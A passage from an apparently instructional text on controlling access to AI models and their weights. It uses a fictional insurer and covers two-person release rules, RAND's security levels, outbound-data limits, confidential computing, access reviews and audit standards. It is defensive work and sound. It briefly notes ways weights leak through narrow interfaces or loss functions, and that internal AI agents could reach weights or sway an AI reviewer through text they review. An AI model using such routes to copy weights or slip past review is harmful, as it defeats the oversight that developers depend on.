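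Signatures would have let users who checked them detect a replaced model, provided the signing key was stored somewhere else. The insurer lets only the pipelines write to its own registry, and its monitoring program raises an alarm if a file changes without an approved proposal.

### Urgent fixes and rollback

Some changes, such as stopping the customer assistant from giving dangerous medical advice, can't wait for a week's trial with two handlers. But a malicious or overconfident employee would most want the power to skip review, and an emergency gives her a good excuse to use it.

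The insurer can resolve most of this conflict by separating a return to something approved from the introduction of something new:

| Action in production | People needed |
|---|---|
| Switch the model off | One |
| Return to an approved earlier version | One |
| Turn on an emergency block that has already passed its tests | One |
| Deploy anything new, including one new line in a prompt | Two |

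As a rule for a version v,

permit if signature(v) is valid, and either v ∈ A, or two authorised people approve v and at least one of them is not an author of v

where A is the list of approved versions. The insurer gives its on-call operator the one-person powers. She keeps the emergency access to safety settings described earlier, but on her own she may only choose among settings that the insurer prepared and signed in advance, such as "block all health questions". If she wants to write a new filter rule at two in the morning, she has to wake a releaser. With three releasers who each answer the phone 80% of the time, independently of each other, the chance that at least one answers is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%.

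A person acting alone could still switch off a working service, or bring back an old version whose flaws she knows how to exploit. To limit the damage, the insurer keeps only the last two or three good versions on the list and removes any that turn out to be unsafe. Each rollback triggers the same alert and next-day review as emergency access. The worst outcome is then an outage or the return of a version that customers have already used, whereas an unreviewed new prompt could contain anything.

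Rollback has to restore the whole signed folder, because nobody would have tested version 8's weights with version 9's prompt. If all the approved versions share the fault, rolling back doesn't help, and the operator has to use a block or switch the model off. If a company rents its model, the provider may already have retired the earlier version.

Under this rule, an employee would have needed another person's approval to make the May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt, but could have removed it alone. The rule would have been less effective against the July update if two people had approved it without seeing the instructions it restored.

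### AI-assisted review

AI models can read every proposed change to prompts, filters and code without getting tired, and there is some evidence that they find faults people miss. The bug that Anthropic released on 26 March had passed several human and automated reviews as well as its tests. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the faulty change and the other code that change depended on, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

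This was one bug, and Anthropic already knew the change contained it. Anthropic's account doesn't include a figure for how often the reviewer flags harmless changes, which matters in daily use. Suppose the insurer makes 200 changes a year, four of them harmful. A reviewer that catches three of the four and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones produces about 23 warnings, of which only three are real. Staff who have dismissed seven false warnings in a row may well dismiss the eighth even if it is real, as Microsoft dismissed its scanner's correct finding.

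The reviewer also needs enough context. Opus 4.7 succeeded when given the complete context, and Anthropic is extending its review tool to provide more of it. Even the full files may not be enough to review an adapter, because methods for reading changes to weights are still at an early stage. Instructions in the proposed text may also influence a model that reviews it, and a model reviewing a change it wrote may overlook its own mistake.

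For these reasons, the insurer lets an AI reviewer block a change or ask questions about it, but doesn't count its approval as one of the two required. An agent that Ana starts acts for Ana, so counting its approval would let her approve her own work.

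## Restricting access to the weights

Signatures show whether someone has changed a model's files, but a thief who only copies the files leaves every signature valid. The thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. According to a report on protecting the weights of leading models (RAND, 2024), training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

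### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from outdated software and exposed passwords to bribery, extortion and armed break-ins. Attackers have used the vast majority of them against real organisations. Eight are probably feasible only for state-level attackers. Strong protection against one kind of attack does little against another, so a company with excellent sign-in security can still lose its model through a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server.

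The report describes five security levels to defend against progressively stronger attackers, and each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND offers them as a yardstick for security teams and stresses that they are not a formal standard.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks of access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups of employees have access. They use multi-factor sign-in, and a log records who opened the weights. |
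| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops. Only the relevant development team has access, using hardware security keys. |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Weights stay in a few central locations. Nobody has permanent access, and even authorised staff work through interfaces that make copying hard. |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Weights stay on physically separate machines with hardware limits on outgoing data. No outside company has access, and one or two people can't reach the machines without further approval. |
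| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stay on a completely isolated network or in specialised tamper-resistant devices. Nobody works with the system alone. |

RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at level 2, but the levels don't cover them until level 3. That is why level 3 has so many more rules about staff. From level 4 up, the most important limits have to be in hardware, because a capable state will probably know of software flaws that the defender doesn't.

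In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet reach level 5, because some of the necessary hardware did not exist. The experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed widely about the top two. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that anything would seriously hinder the most capable states.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

Each extra copy of the weights is another place to steal them from. At level 2, an organisation either prevents staff from making unprotected copies or regularly searches its network for them. At level 3, it might keep one copy each for training, research and production. Each new copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

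RAND also suggests limits on the number of people with each kind of access at level 3:

- 100 people may run their own code on the weights, in an environment that limits how much data comes out.
- 50 people may work with the weights directly, on a network with no outside connections.
- 20 people may make copies.

Everyone else uses a narrower interface that, for example, accepts text and returns text. Designing an interface that doesn't leak the weights is difficult. Even a function that returns only the weight at a given position can expose the whole model, because a program can call it for every position and reassemble the weights. An engineer who is allowed to choose any loss function (the quantity to be minimised in training) can also use it to extract the weights.

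The experts argued more about how many people should have access to the weights than about most of the other advice. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

Some simple arithmetic supports a low number. Suppose an attacker has a probability p of taking over any one holder's account in a year, and that the accounts are independent. With n holders, the chance that at least one account is compromised is

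1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2%, this comes to 98% for 200 holders and 33% for 20. Cutting the number of holders tenfold helps a great deal, but a one-in-three chance of losing the model each year is still far too high. The company could reduce the risk further by making each account safer or by requiring more than one account to access the weights.

### Two-party control

Anthropic took the second approach as well as the first. In May 2025, Anthropic described an automated system that takes an employee who needs the weights through four steps:

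1. **Hardware key.** The employee signs in with a physical security key. A thief who has only her password can't get past this step.
2. **Stated reason.** She writes a justification for the access.
3. **Second person.** Another authorised person approves the request when she makes it. An approval from last month doesn't count.
4. **Automatic expiry.** The access ends by itself after a limited period.

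Removing standing access also helps the security team. The team has to watch fewer open routes to the weights, and any use of the weights without a matching request is suspicious.

Under this system, an attacker who wants to make and approve a request himself needs two accounts. The chance that at least two are compromised in a year is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

| Holders | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
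|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98% | 91% |
| 20 | 33% | 6% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.1% |

Requiring a second person barely helps when there are 200 holders, because an attacker can probably find two weak accounts among them. Two-party control therefore works best with a short list of holders, such as the insurer's three operators. The figures slightly overstate the risk because they count any two accounts compromised in the same year, while an attacker needs both at once.

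More importantly, they are too optimistic because accounts are not independent in practice. Holders work in the same building, use the same sign-in system and receive the same emails. Suppose that in one year out of ten, a phishing campaign has a 20% chance of catching each of the 20 holders, and that the other nine years are safe. Each account still has a 2% chance of compromise in an average year. The chance of losing at least one account falls to 10%, but the chance of losing at least two rises from 6% to 9%. The second approval therefore adds almost no protection, because an attacker who gets one account nearly always gets another.

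Approving requests without reading them does similar damage. With 20 independent holders, there is a 27% chance that exactly one account is compromised in a year. The attacker can then send a request from that account and wait for a colleague to approve it. If colleagues approve half of all requests without reading them, the attacker's chance of getting access rises from 6% to about 20%. Phoning the requester before approving would stop most such attempts, and 20 holders make few enough requests for this to be practical.

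The approval must also be impossible to skip. RAND warns about features that force a change through and about people who bypass the standard tools and access files directly. At level 4, it adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code guarding the weights takes effect, so that an attacker who controls several employees' computers can't propose and approve a malicious change overnight. When Anthropic announced its system, it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining work.

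### Limits on outgoing data

Weight files are enormous, and a defender can take advantage of that. If a secure network can send out only a trickle of data, a thief who has beaten every other control still needs a long time to get the model out. A file of S bytes leaves over a connection of r bits per second in

t = 8 × S / r

A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 1 terabyte. Sending it would take 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, a normal speed inside a data centre. At 10 megabits per second it would take nine days, long enough that somebody would have a fair chance of noticing the transfer.

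A thief doesn't need the whole file. Models still work reasonably well with each weight compressed to 4 bits. Many large models also consist partly of separate "experts", only a few of which process any one token, and RAND thinks even a quarter of the weights might carry dangerous abilities.

| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 10 Gbit/s | Time at 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 9 days |
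| All the weights at 4 bits each | 250 GB | 3 minutes | 2.3 days |
| A quarter of the 4-bit weights | 62.5 GB | 50 seconds | 14 hours |
| A small adapter | 100 MB | Under a second | 80 seconds |

RAND therefore advises setting limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is. The right limit also depends on how quickly the company notices a leak. If that takes three days and the smallest useful copy is 62.5 GB, the connection has to stay below about 1.9 megabits per second.

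The last row of the table matters most to a company like the insurer. Limits on outgoing data protect huge models but do almost nothing to protect an adapter, which may contain traces of confidential claim files.

Speed limits alone don't stop a thief who copies the weights slowly, so the total amount copied needs a limit too. For researchers at level 3, RAND suggests a quota of 1 GB a month each and gives an example maximum of 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need about five years to remove the 62.5 GB copy, but all 50 accounts together could do it in under six weeks, so a company also needs a limit on the combined total. RAND's example is 1% of the model's size per year, or 10 GB for a 1 TB model. Fifty people using their full quotas would reach that limit in six days.

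At level 4, the limit applies to every connection, and the hardware enforces it, for example with cables that can't carry more. The suggested ceiling is 5% of the model's size per year. For a 1 TB model, that is about 1,600 bytes a second, or 400 tokens if a token averages four characters. Eight customers receiving 50 tokens a second each would use the whole allowance. A company could serve more people by adding sites, each with its own copy and allowance, but a thief who controlled 20 sites could steal the whole model within a year by taking a different twentieth from each.

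This helps explain why the experts had what RAND calls a heated debate about these limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and caused almost no disruption, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both views seem partly right, since strict limits suit a research cluster whose users mostly need charts and test scores, but a busy public service sends out too much text for the 5% ceiling to be realistic.

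In May 2025, Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on how fast data could leave its systems, and planned to tighten them until a thief would struggle to copy the model weights before someone noticed. Anthropic considered this the most unusual of its more than 100 security controls. The limits also brought an early benefit, because the company first had to work out what data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic added that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

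### Encryption and attested hardware

Encryption makes a stolen file useless to anyone without the key. The difficulty is that a model can't run while its weights are encrypted, so some machine has to hold both the weights and the key. Confidential computing keeps them in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware whose contents the machine's own administrators can't read. The process has three steps:

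1. The company encrypts the weights W with a key K and stores only the result, C = Encrypt(K, W).
2. A machine that needs the model goes through the same attestation check as the insurer's training machine. If it passes, the key service sends K in a form that only the machine's protected environment can open.
3. The protected environment decrypts the weights, runs the model and lets out nothing except the answers.

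A thief who takes the disk gets only C. An operator with full control of the machine can switch it off or delete C but can't read W. In the insurer's table, operators have no permission to read the models but could probably bypass that restriction, and this protection makes doing so harder.

RAND sets stricter conditions for level 4. The protected environment should generate the key itself and never release it. It should run only signed, pre-audited code that cannot output the weights or the key. It should also withstand physical attacks, which the versions available for AI chips in 2024 did not. The experts still agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step.

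The list of approved software becomes as sensitive as the key, because anyone who can add an entry could approve a program that copies the weights out. A company should count anyone with that ability among its 20 holders and require a second approval for each new entry.

Spare keys are another risk, because an attacker could use them too. At level 5, RAND therefore allows no recovery system for keys to the weights, so a company that loses a key loses that copy of its model. Few companies would accept this without keeping several copies under separate keys, which again gives a thief more copies to steal.

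### Insiders and cloud partners

A company also has to decide which of its own people to defend against. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. The standard covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders and state hackers who specifically target Anthropic.

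The policy defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who had persistent access to "systems that process model weights" or could request temporary access to them. The definition did not mention skill, so the standard excluded even an unskilled employee who could start a two-party request. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change a minor revision. It took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4.

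The exclusion is a large one, because the people with access to the weights are the insiders best placed to steal them. RAND designed its level 3 to stop insiders, including people with authorised access. ASL-3 otherwise covered roughly the same attackers, so it was weaker than level 3 against insiders. Two-party control still gives some protection against a dishonest employee, since she has to persuade a colleague, but Anthropic didn't promise that this would be enough.

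The wording also caused a dispute about cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own data centres that process Claude's weights, and critics argued that the standard was not met because of the access their staff have. They said that managers and executives can reach the machines and, with some support from above, could avoid the usual supervision. A moderately skilled team with unlimited physical access could then probably read the unencrypted weights. Some of these companies also compete with Anthropic, which gives them a motive to do so.

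The critics argued that if the cloud companies' staff counted as sophisticated insiders, the policy excluded many more people than readers would expect, including some at rival firms. Otherwise, the critics said, Anthropic had promised strong protection against those staff and was probably breaking that promise.

An Anthropic employee replied that he had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and could not explain why the policy was worded differently. On his reading, the standard covered theft by cloud staff who had only physical access to the machines, and he believed that Anthropic was highly protected against them. He did not know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' controls. He added that a theft by someone the standard did not cover would still be a security incident.

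Another reply cited AWS's Nitro System, the hardware and software underneath Amazon's cloud servers. AWS says its staff have no way to reach customers' data, even for maintenance, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The critics answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success.

There is good evidence on how Nitro handles staff who try to log in, but weaker evidence on how it handles someone who opens the machine. RAND found that protected environments on AI chips did not resist physical attacks, which supports the critics on physical access. In Anthropic's favour, it required its partners to have controls equivalent to its own, including protection against insiders, audit logs, penetration tests and approval before anyone deploys a model. The critics also conceded that the number of people involved might be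 in the tens. A test in which a skilled team tried to extract weights from a partner's machines would do more to settle the dispute than further argument about the definition.

Using a cloud company also limits how tightly a developer can restrict access to the weights. RAND suspected that standard cloud services couldn't meet its level 4 requirements for isolated storage, though a specially built service might.

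AI agents working inside a company are a newer kind of insider. They read internal documents, run code and may be able to reach systems that hold weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures that block harmful actions by the company's own models when they are used internally. No agent should be able to request a copy of the weights. As with production changes, an agent's approval shouldn't meet the requirement for a second person's approval.

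### What developers promise in 2026

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. It no longer uses the AI Safety Levels to set future requirements, but Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic's 2026 policy separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against state-level attackers falls mostly in the second category. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would need protection against theft by states before it had a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. The 2026 policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for developers of such models, and Anthropic says it can't commit to this alone.

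The standard for insiders has changed in a similar way. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic now recommends that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This is much stricter than the 2025 standard, but it is a recommendation for the industry. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work centrally and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also promises ambitious research into stopping the best-resourced attackers, and reported in April 2026 that the first projects had begun.

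Anthropic's reason for not committing alone is that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It does promise to delay its own work if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't yet show that the risks are under control. The argument against acting alone has some force for decisions about whether to develop a model at all. It is less convincing for security, because a company that protects its weights better also keeps them from its competitors. The main drawback is slower work, and a company could accept some of that delay without stopping.

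The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's security levels directly. It recommends roughly level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, level 3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for those that could automate it. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind says the whole field would have to adopt level 4.

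The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires that a model reaching its "High" threshold for dangerous abilities have security controls to match. If a model reached the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate controls. That is a firmer promise about the most dangerous models than Google DeepMind or Anthropic makes, but its value depends on controls that OpenAI had yet to define. Google DeepMind's levels are easier for an outsider to compare with a published list of measures. Anthropic has described in the most detail how its controls for weights work in practice.

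### The cost to research

Most of these controls take up researchers' time. Suppose a company has 200 researchers who each need the weights twice a day and wait 15 minutes for approval each time. Together they lose 100 hours a day, equivalent to about 12 full-time staff, and the approvers lose time too. If 180 of them can do their work through a restricted interface, the loss falls to 10 hours.

Good interfaces are the best way to reduce the conflict between security and speed. In 2024, Anthropic planned to give researchers convenient tools that don't require direct access to the weights. Such tools suit people who test a model's answers or fine-tune it in standard ways, but are less suitable for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. RAND notes that popular software for interpretability and debugging gives full access to the weights and so wouldn't meet its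 security level 3. Simply enforcing that standard would slow down some of the research meant to make a company's models safer. An isolated room where these researchers can work freely is a reasonable solution, but it is expensive to expand.

The costs rise steeply after level 3. At level 4, staff can't bring phones or laptops near the machines, the security team has about 100 people, and it can veto changes that the company wants for commercial reasons. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail the security review because it depends on so much other code, so the company would have to put great effort into securing it or write its own. The experts disagreed most about measures like these, both on how much they would help and how much they would cost.

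A company that protects its weights this well may still fail to protect the knowledge used to create them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five-level approach to the techniques behind a model. A researcher can pass on some of these techniques in a short conversation, which limits on outgoing data would not stop. The main defence is to give each person only the part of the knowledge they need. At the top two levels, this could mean isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Much of research is talking to colleagues about what worked, so these rules would probably slow it more than any approval system for weights.

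Level 3 seems justified for any company whose model would be dangerous if criminals obtained it. Most of the staff who lose direct access never needed it, and two-party control works much better when few people have access. The case for level 4 depends on whether states would gain from stealing the model. Some level 4 measures take years to build, so a company that waits until it has a model states would want to steal will start too late.

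### When the weights are public

RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model against theft once its developer has published the weights. The insurer's three base models are public, but it still has to control its own copies for other reasons.

The first reason to restrict access is to protect the integrity of the weights. An attacker who alters the insurer's copy can change what 38 claims handlers read, even though a thief gains nothing by copying weights that are already public. RAND's list of controls for weights includes regular checks of hashes and digital signatures, which are just as useful for public models. The insurer should make the first check when it downloads the files, by comparing their hashes with those the publisher gives. Otherwise it may protect a copy that somebody has already tampered with.

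Permission to call the model matters as well. An outsider can run the same base model at home, but calling the insurer's copy might also let him see its claim files and use its computers for free. He can practise on the public version, with no quotas or logs, until he finds a request that works, so the insurer's own filters and logs have to be good enough to catch an attack he has already tested.

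The insurer's changes to the model are not public. Its adapters may reproduce parts of claim files, so the rules on copying still apply to the adapters and to any full model that incorporates them. The insurer could encrypt the adapters and give the base weights ordinary protection, which would cost less than guarding everything equally.

For a developer considering publication, the most important permission is the one to publish the weights, because publishing gives everyone a copy that no expiry date or later review can take back. The developer should require at least as many approvals to publish as to make an internal copy, and the approvers should have seen how the model behaves with its safeguards removed.

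## Reviewing access and proving it to an auditor

The insurer may have good reasons for all its grants when it approves them, but those reasons stop applying as people and projects change. It therefore has to review existing grants regularly, and an auditor will want evidence that it does.

### How access grows

Suppose Ben, one of the insurer's tuners, moves to the fraud investigation team. His new manager requests permission for him to call the fraud model and gets it within a day, because Ben can't work without it. His old permissions don't hold anyone up, so nobody asks to remove them, and months later he can still fine-tune the claims model.

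End dates catch many such cases, but the reason for a grant can lapse before the grant expires. If the insurer cancels a three-month project in its second week, the project's grants may run for another ten weeks.

Unneeded access is harder to spot for programs than for people, because programs don't resign or change teams, and nobody notices when they stop working. A pipeline built for a cancelled pilot can keep a working key for years. According to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), 46% of the organisations in IBM's study secured the identities of programs in their AI workflows. Of those, 55% managed machine identities throughout their life, or about a quarter of the whole sample. Every organisation in the study had suffered a data breach, so the share elsewhere may differ.

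### The review procedure

The insurer reviews its grants every three months, in four steps:

1. **Export.** An auditor exports every grant from the systems that enforce access, including the model registry, the gateway and the cloud platform. The insurer's own table of roles would be the wrong starting point, because it lists only what the insurer meant to allow. The export covers programs as well as people, and shows which service identities each person can run code under.
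2. **Compare with use.** A program adds the recorded reason and the date of last use to each grant. It also searches the logs for actions that match no grant.
3. **Ask the owner.** The manager responsible for each model renews, narrows or removes each grant. If she doesn't answer within two weeks, the grant ends. Another manager reviews any grants she holds herself.
4. **Remove and test.** An access administrator removes the grant and ends any open sessions. A test program then tries the same action with the account's old credentials, which should fail.

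The last step matters because a removal can appear to succeed when it hasn't. The person may hold the same permission through a second role, or a key issued earlier may still work.

A manager who is sent hundreds of permissions to approve will probably approve them all. The insurer therefore shows her the 38 ordinary claims handlers as one group, which she compares with the staff directory. She reviews permissions to fine-tune, promote or copy a model, or to grant access, one by one, starting with the unused ones.

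### Measures for the insurer

Suppose the latest export lists 240 grants. Of these, 75 apply only to the recovery environment, which nobody uses unless production fails, so the insurer leaves them out when it counts unused grants.

| Measure | How the insurer calculates it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unused grants | Grants with no use in 90 days ÷ grants outside recovery | 33 / 165 = 20% |
| Expired reasons | Grants whose stated task is over ÷ all grants | 12 / 240 = 5% |
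| Time to revoke | Time from the end of the need until access stops working | Median 6 hours, longest 41 days |
| Failed removals | Removed grants that still work when tested ÷ all removals | 2 / 30 = 7% |

An unused grant may still be necessary. One of the three releasers may have had nothing to release this quarter, but the insurer needs her when the other two are ill. A target of zero unused grants would also encourage people to make pointless calls to keep their access.

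The time to revoke comes from seven cases. Six took 2, 3, 4, 6, 20 and 30 hours, and the seventh was a pipeline whose key worked for 41 days after its project ended. The median of six hours looks excellent but doesn't reflect the pipeline's long delay, while the mean is more than six days. The insurer should report the longest case as well as the median. It should also measure the time from when the need for access ends. If it measured from when somebody told the access administrator, Ben's forgotten permission wouldn't count as a delay.

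The interval between reviews largely determines how many outdated grants exist at any time. If m reasons lapse each month without anyone reporting it, and the insurer reviews every R months, the number of outdated grants rises to m × R just before each review and averages

m × R / 2

If four grants a month become outdated without being reported, a quarterly review finds 12, and an average of six are in force at any time. A yearly review would find 48, with an average of 24 in force. Monthly reviews would cut the average to two, but managers would have to do three times as many reviews as with a quarterly schedule. A reasonable compromise is to review permissions to copy weights or grant access every month, and all other permissions quarterly.

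### An auditor's test using HITRUST

An outside assessor needs a fixed set of requirements to judge the insurer against. HITRUST's AI security certification has up to 44 requirements. The insurer is eligible because it builds models into its own systems. HITRUST gives the example of a job board whose staff upload CVs to another company's chatbot, which is not eligible because it has no AI system of its own to certify. The certificate lasts one or two years, depending on the general security assessment it accompanies.

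One requirement covers the ability to access and modify deployed models, and another covers the ability to interact with the production model. HITRUST has now published the specification, and the wording of both is the same as in the HITRUST draft. The requirement on accessing and modifying models has three elements:

- The organisation restricts access and modification to the least privilege necessary.
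- It follows its own policies on approving, revoking and periodically reviewing access.
- It follows its own policy on authentication, which must call for multi-factor sign-in or similar protection.

The assessor examines these elements at five levels. The last column of the table gives invented results for the insurer.

| Level | What the assessor examines | The insurer's evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
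| Policy | Whether a policy covers each element | The role table, rules on approval and sign-in | 3 of 3 elements |
| Procedure | Whether procedures explain how to carry out each element | Steps for requests, reviews and removals | 3 of 3 elements |
| Implemented | Whether each element works in practice, with samples where possible | The export, sign-in settings, sampled approvals and removals | 2 of 3 elements |
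| Measured | Whether the organisation measures how each element performs | Unused grants, time to revoke | 2 of 3 elements |
| Managed | How often the organisation deals with the problems it finds | A record of each problem and its fix | 4 of 5 problems |

The insurer loses an element under "implemented" because its policy requires access to be revoked within a day, but the pipeline kept its key for 41 days. It loses another under "measured" because it has never calculated what share of sign-ins use a second factor. HITRUST's rubric then converts findings like these into scores. Judging the levels separately prevents a company from using a perfect policy to conceal that nobody follows it.

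To check interaction with the production model, the assessor reviews the model's security settings. HITRUST's requirement has five elements: access management, authentication, and each of three routes to the model (APIs, the application, and tools such as agents). Anyone may use the insurer's customer assistant through the website, so the insurer has to show that no other route to it is open. The requirement doesn't specify multi-factor sign-in, which would be impractical for website visitors.

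The requirements leave a lot to the organisation's own policies, including how often periodic reviews happen and whether an approval must include a written reason. A company whose policy called for a review every three years could arguably comply by following it.

A company that rents its model may be able to rely on the provider's assessment for the whole requirement on accessing and modifying models. It can rely on that assessment for only part of the requirement on interaction, because it still controls which of its own staff and programs call the model.

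### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, sets firmer time limits in version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (June 2026) lists checks for organisations that develop or fine-tune models.

| Subject | HITRUST | AI Controls Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Access reviews | Periodic, at an interval the organisation chooses | At least yearly, and after significant changes |
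| Powerful roles | Least privilege | Least privilege, and only for a limited period |
| Ending access | As the organisation's policy says | "In a timely manner" |
| Programs and agents | Least privilege for the data and tools a generative model can use | An inventory that separates people, service accounts and AI agents |

Reviewing access once a year, the minimum, is still slow and would leave the insurer with an average of 24 outdated grants. The Matrix also requires an independent assessment every year. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) adds that the assessors should be independent of the teams that develop and run the system.

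The identity domain contains most of what an access auditor needs. It calls for approval before anyone gets access to models or datasets, logs of each grant, and access lists on model stores. Another check has auditors confirm that no individual can reach both raw training data and production models. Taken literally, this would stop claims handlers who can open claim files from calling a model trained on them. But the check appears under privileged roles, so it is presumably aimed at engineers and administrators.

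None of the 13 controls in the separate model-security domain covers who may access the weights. They deal mostly with the model itself, for example by requiring checksums at least yearly and a signature check whenever someone loads the model from storage or hands it over. An auditor who read only this domain could confirm that the claims model was unaltered and not check who could copy it.

Some of the guidelines also need correcting. One control restricts AI agents to the tools they need, but the audit steps listed under it cover consent for training on personal data and the removal of people's records. An auditor who followed those steps would not check an agent's permissions. The insurer should give its auditor the text of the control and agree on a test for it, such as listing every tool each agent can call and comparing the list with the agent's task.

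### How much a sample shows

A program can compare all 240 grants with the logs, but only a person can judge whether a written reason makes sense. Auditors usually read a sample. If a share p of grants lack a valid reason, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is 5%, a sample of 25 has a 72% chance of including at least one bad grant, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. The formula assumes a long list. The insurer's list has only 240 grants, 12 of them bad, so each good grant the auditor reads noticeably raises the share of bad ones among the rest. This makes the chances slightly better, at 74% and 97%.

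A sample without any bad grants does not show that there are none. The largest share of bad grants that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives 11% for a sample of 25 and just under 5% for a sample of 60. An auditor who finds good reasons for all 25 grants in a sample can say with 95% confidence only that no more than about one grant in nine is bad. To rule out a rate of 1% with the same confidence, she would need a sample of 299. The insurer has fewer grants than that, so she might as well read them all.

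Random sampling also treats every grant as equally important. Suppose one operator has kept permission to copy weights after changing jobs. A random sample of 25 out of 240 grants has a 90% chance of missing that one. The auditor should check every permission to copy weights or grant access, and sample only from the rest.

A sample of recorded grants can't reveal access that nobody recorded, such as a connection that an engineer opened by hand. The auditor therefore also needs to pick actions from the production logs and look for the grant that allowed each one. She should draw the sample of grants herself from a fresh export, because a manager who chooses the examples will probably choose tidy ones.

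A valid reason also doesn't show that the person kept to it, so the auditor still needs the comparison with logged use.

### IBM's 97% figure

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* found that 97% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. People who argue for stricter access control often quote this figure. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed people at 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these organisations, 13% (about 78) reported a breach involving their AI models or applications, so the 97% represents about 76 organisations.

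The meaning of "proper" is unclear. In its press release, IBM (2025) wrote that these organisations reported having no AI access controls, which is a stronger claim. A company that protected its model with one shared password would fit the report's description but not the press release's. The answers also came from people at the breached organisations, who are likely to judge the controls harshly so soon after a breach.

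More importantly, the 2025 report gives no comparable figure for organisations whose AI was not breached. If 97% of those organisations also lacked proper controls, the result would not show whether access controls prevent breaches. Access controls may also not stop some of the kinds of incident reported. In 21% of the organisations with an AI incident, attackers manipulated a model's inputs to make it misbehave, which a caller with a valid account can do.

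The 2026 edition partly fills the gap. It covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), roughly one in five reported an AI-related breach, and 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls. Only 40% of all the organisations used access controls on AI models and data. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) gives the exact share with an AI incident as 21%, which allows a rough comparison:

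| | AI breach | No AI breach reported | Share with an AI breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| With access controls | 10 | 231 | 4% |
| Without | 116 | 245 | 32% |

On these figures, organisations without access controls were almost eight times as likely to report an AI breach. That is much better evidence than the 97% alone, but the table is valid only if the two survey questions measured the same thing, which they may not have. Emerging Europe notes that "proper" controls included role-based access and multi-factor sign-in, so an organisation with weaker controls might count as having them in one answer and lacking them in the other.

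Organisations that control access well probably do other security work well too, which could explain part of the difference. Companies that use no AI may bias the comparison the other way, since they have neither AI access controls nor AI breaches. The sample wasn't random, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. IBM also sells identity and access products. Each year's study uses different organisations, so the fall from 97% to 92% doesn't show that any of them improved.

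The survey therefore supports treating missing access controls as a warning sign, but it can't show how much the insurer's own risk would fall if the insurer added them. The most common AI incidents in the 2026 study were cloud misconfigurations and compromised applications, APIs or plug-ins, at 27% each (IBM (2026)). This suggests the review should cover the systems around the model as carefully as the model itself.

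### What the law requires

Laws on access to models mostly apply to developers of the most capable models. These laws can require a developer to publish its security practices, follow them, or let an outsider check them, but few laws require all three.

| Rule | Publish | Put into practice | Be audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | A summary of the safety framework, where necessary | Restrict access to unreleased weights | Check who is authorised to reach the weights at least every six months |
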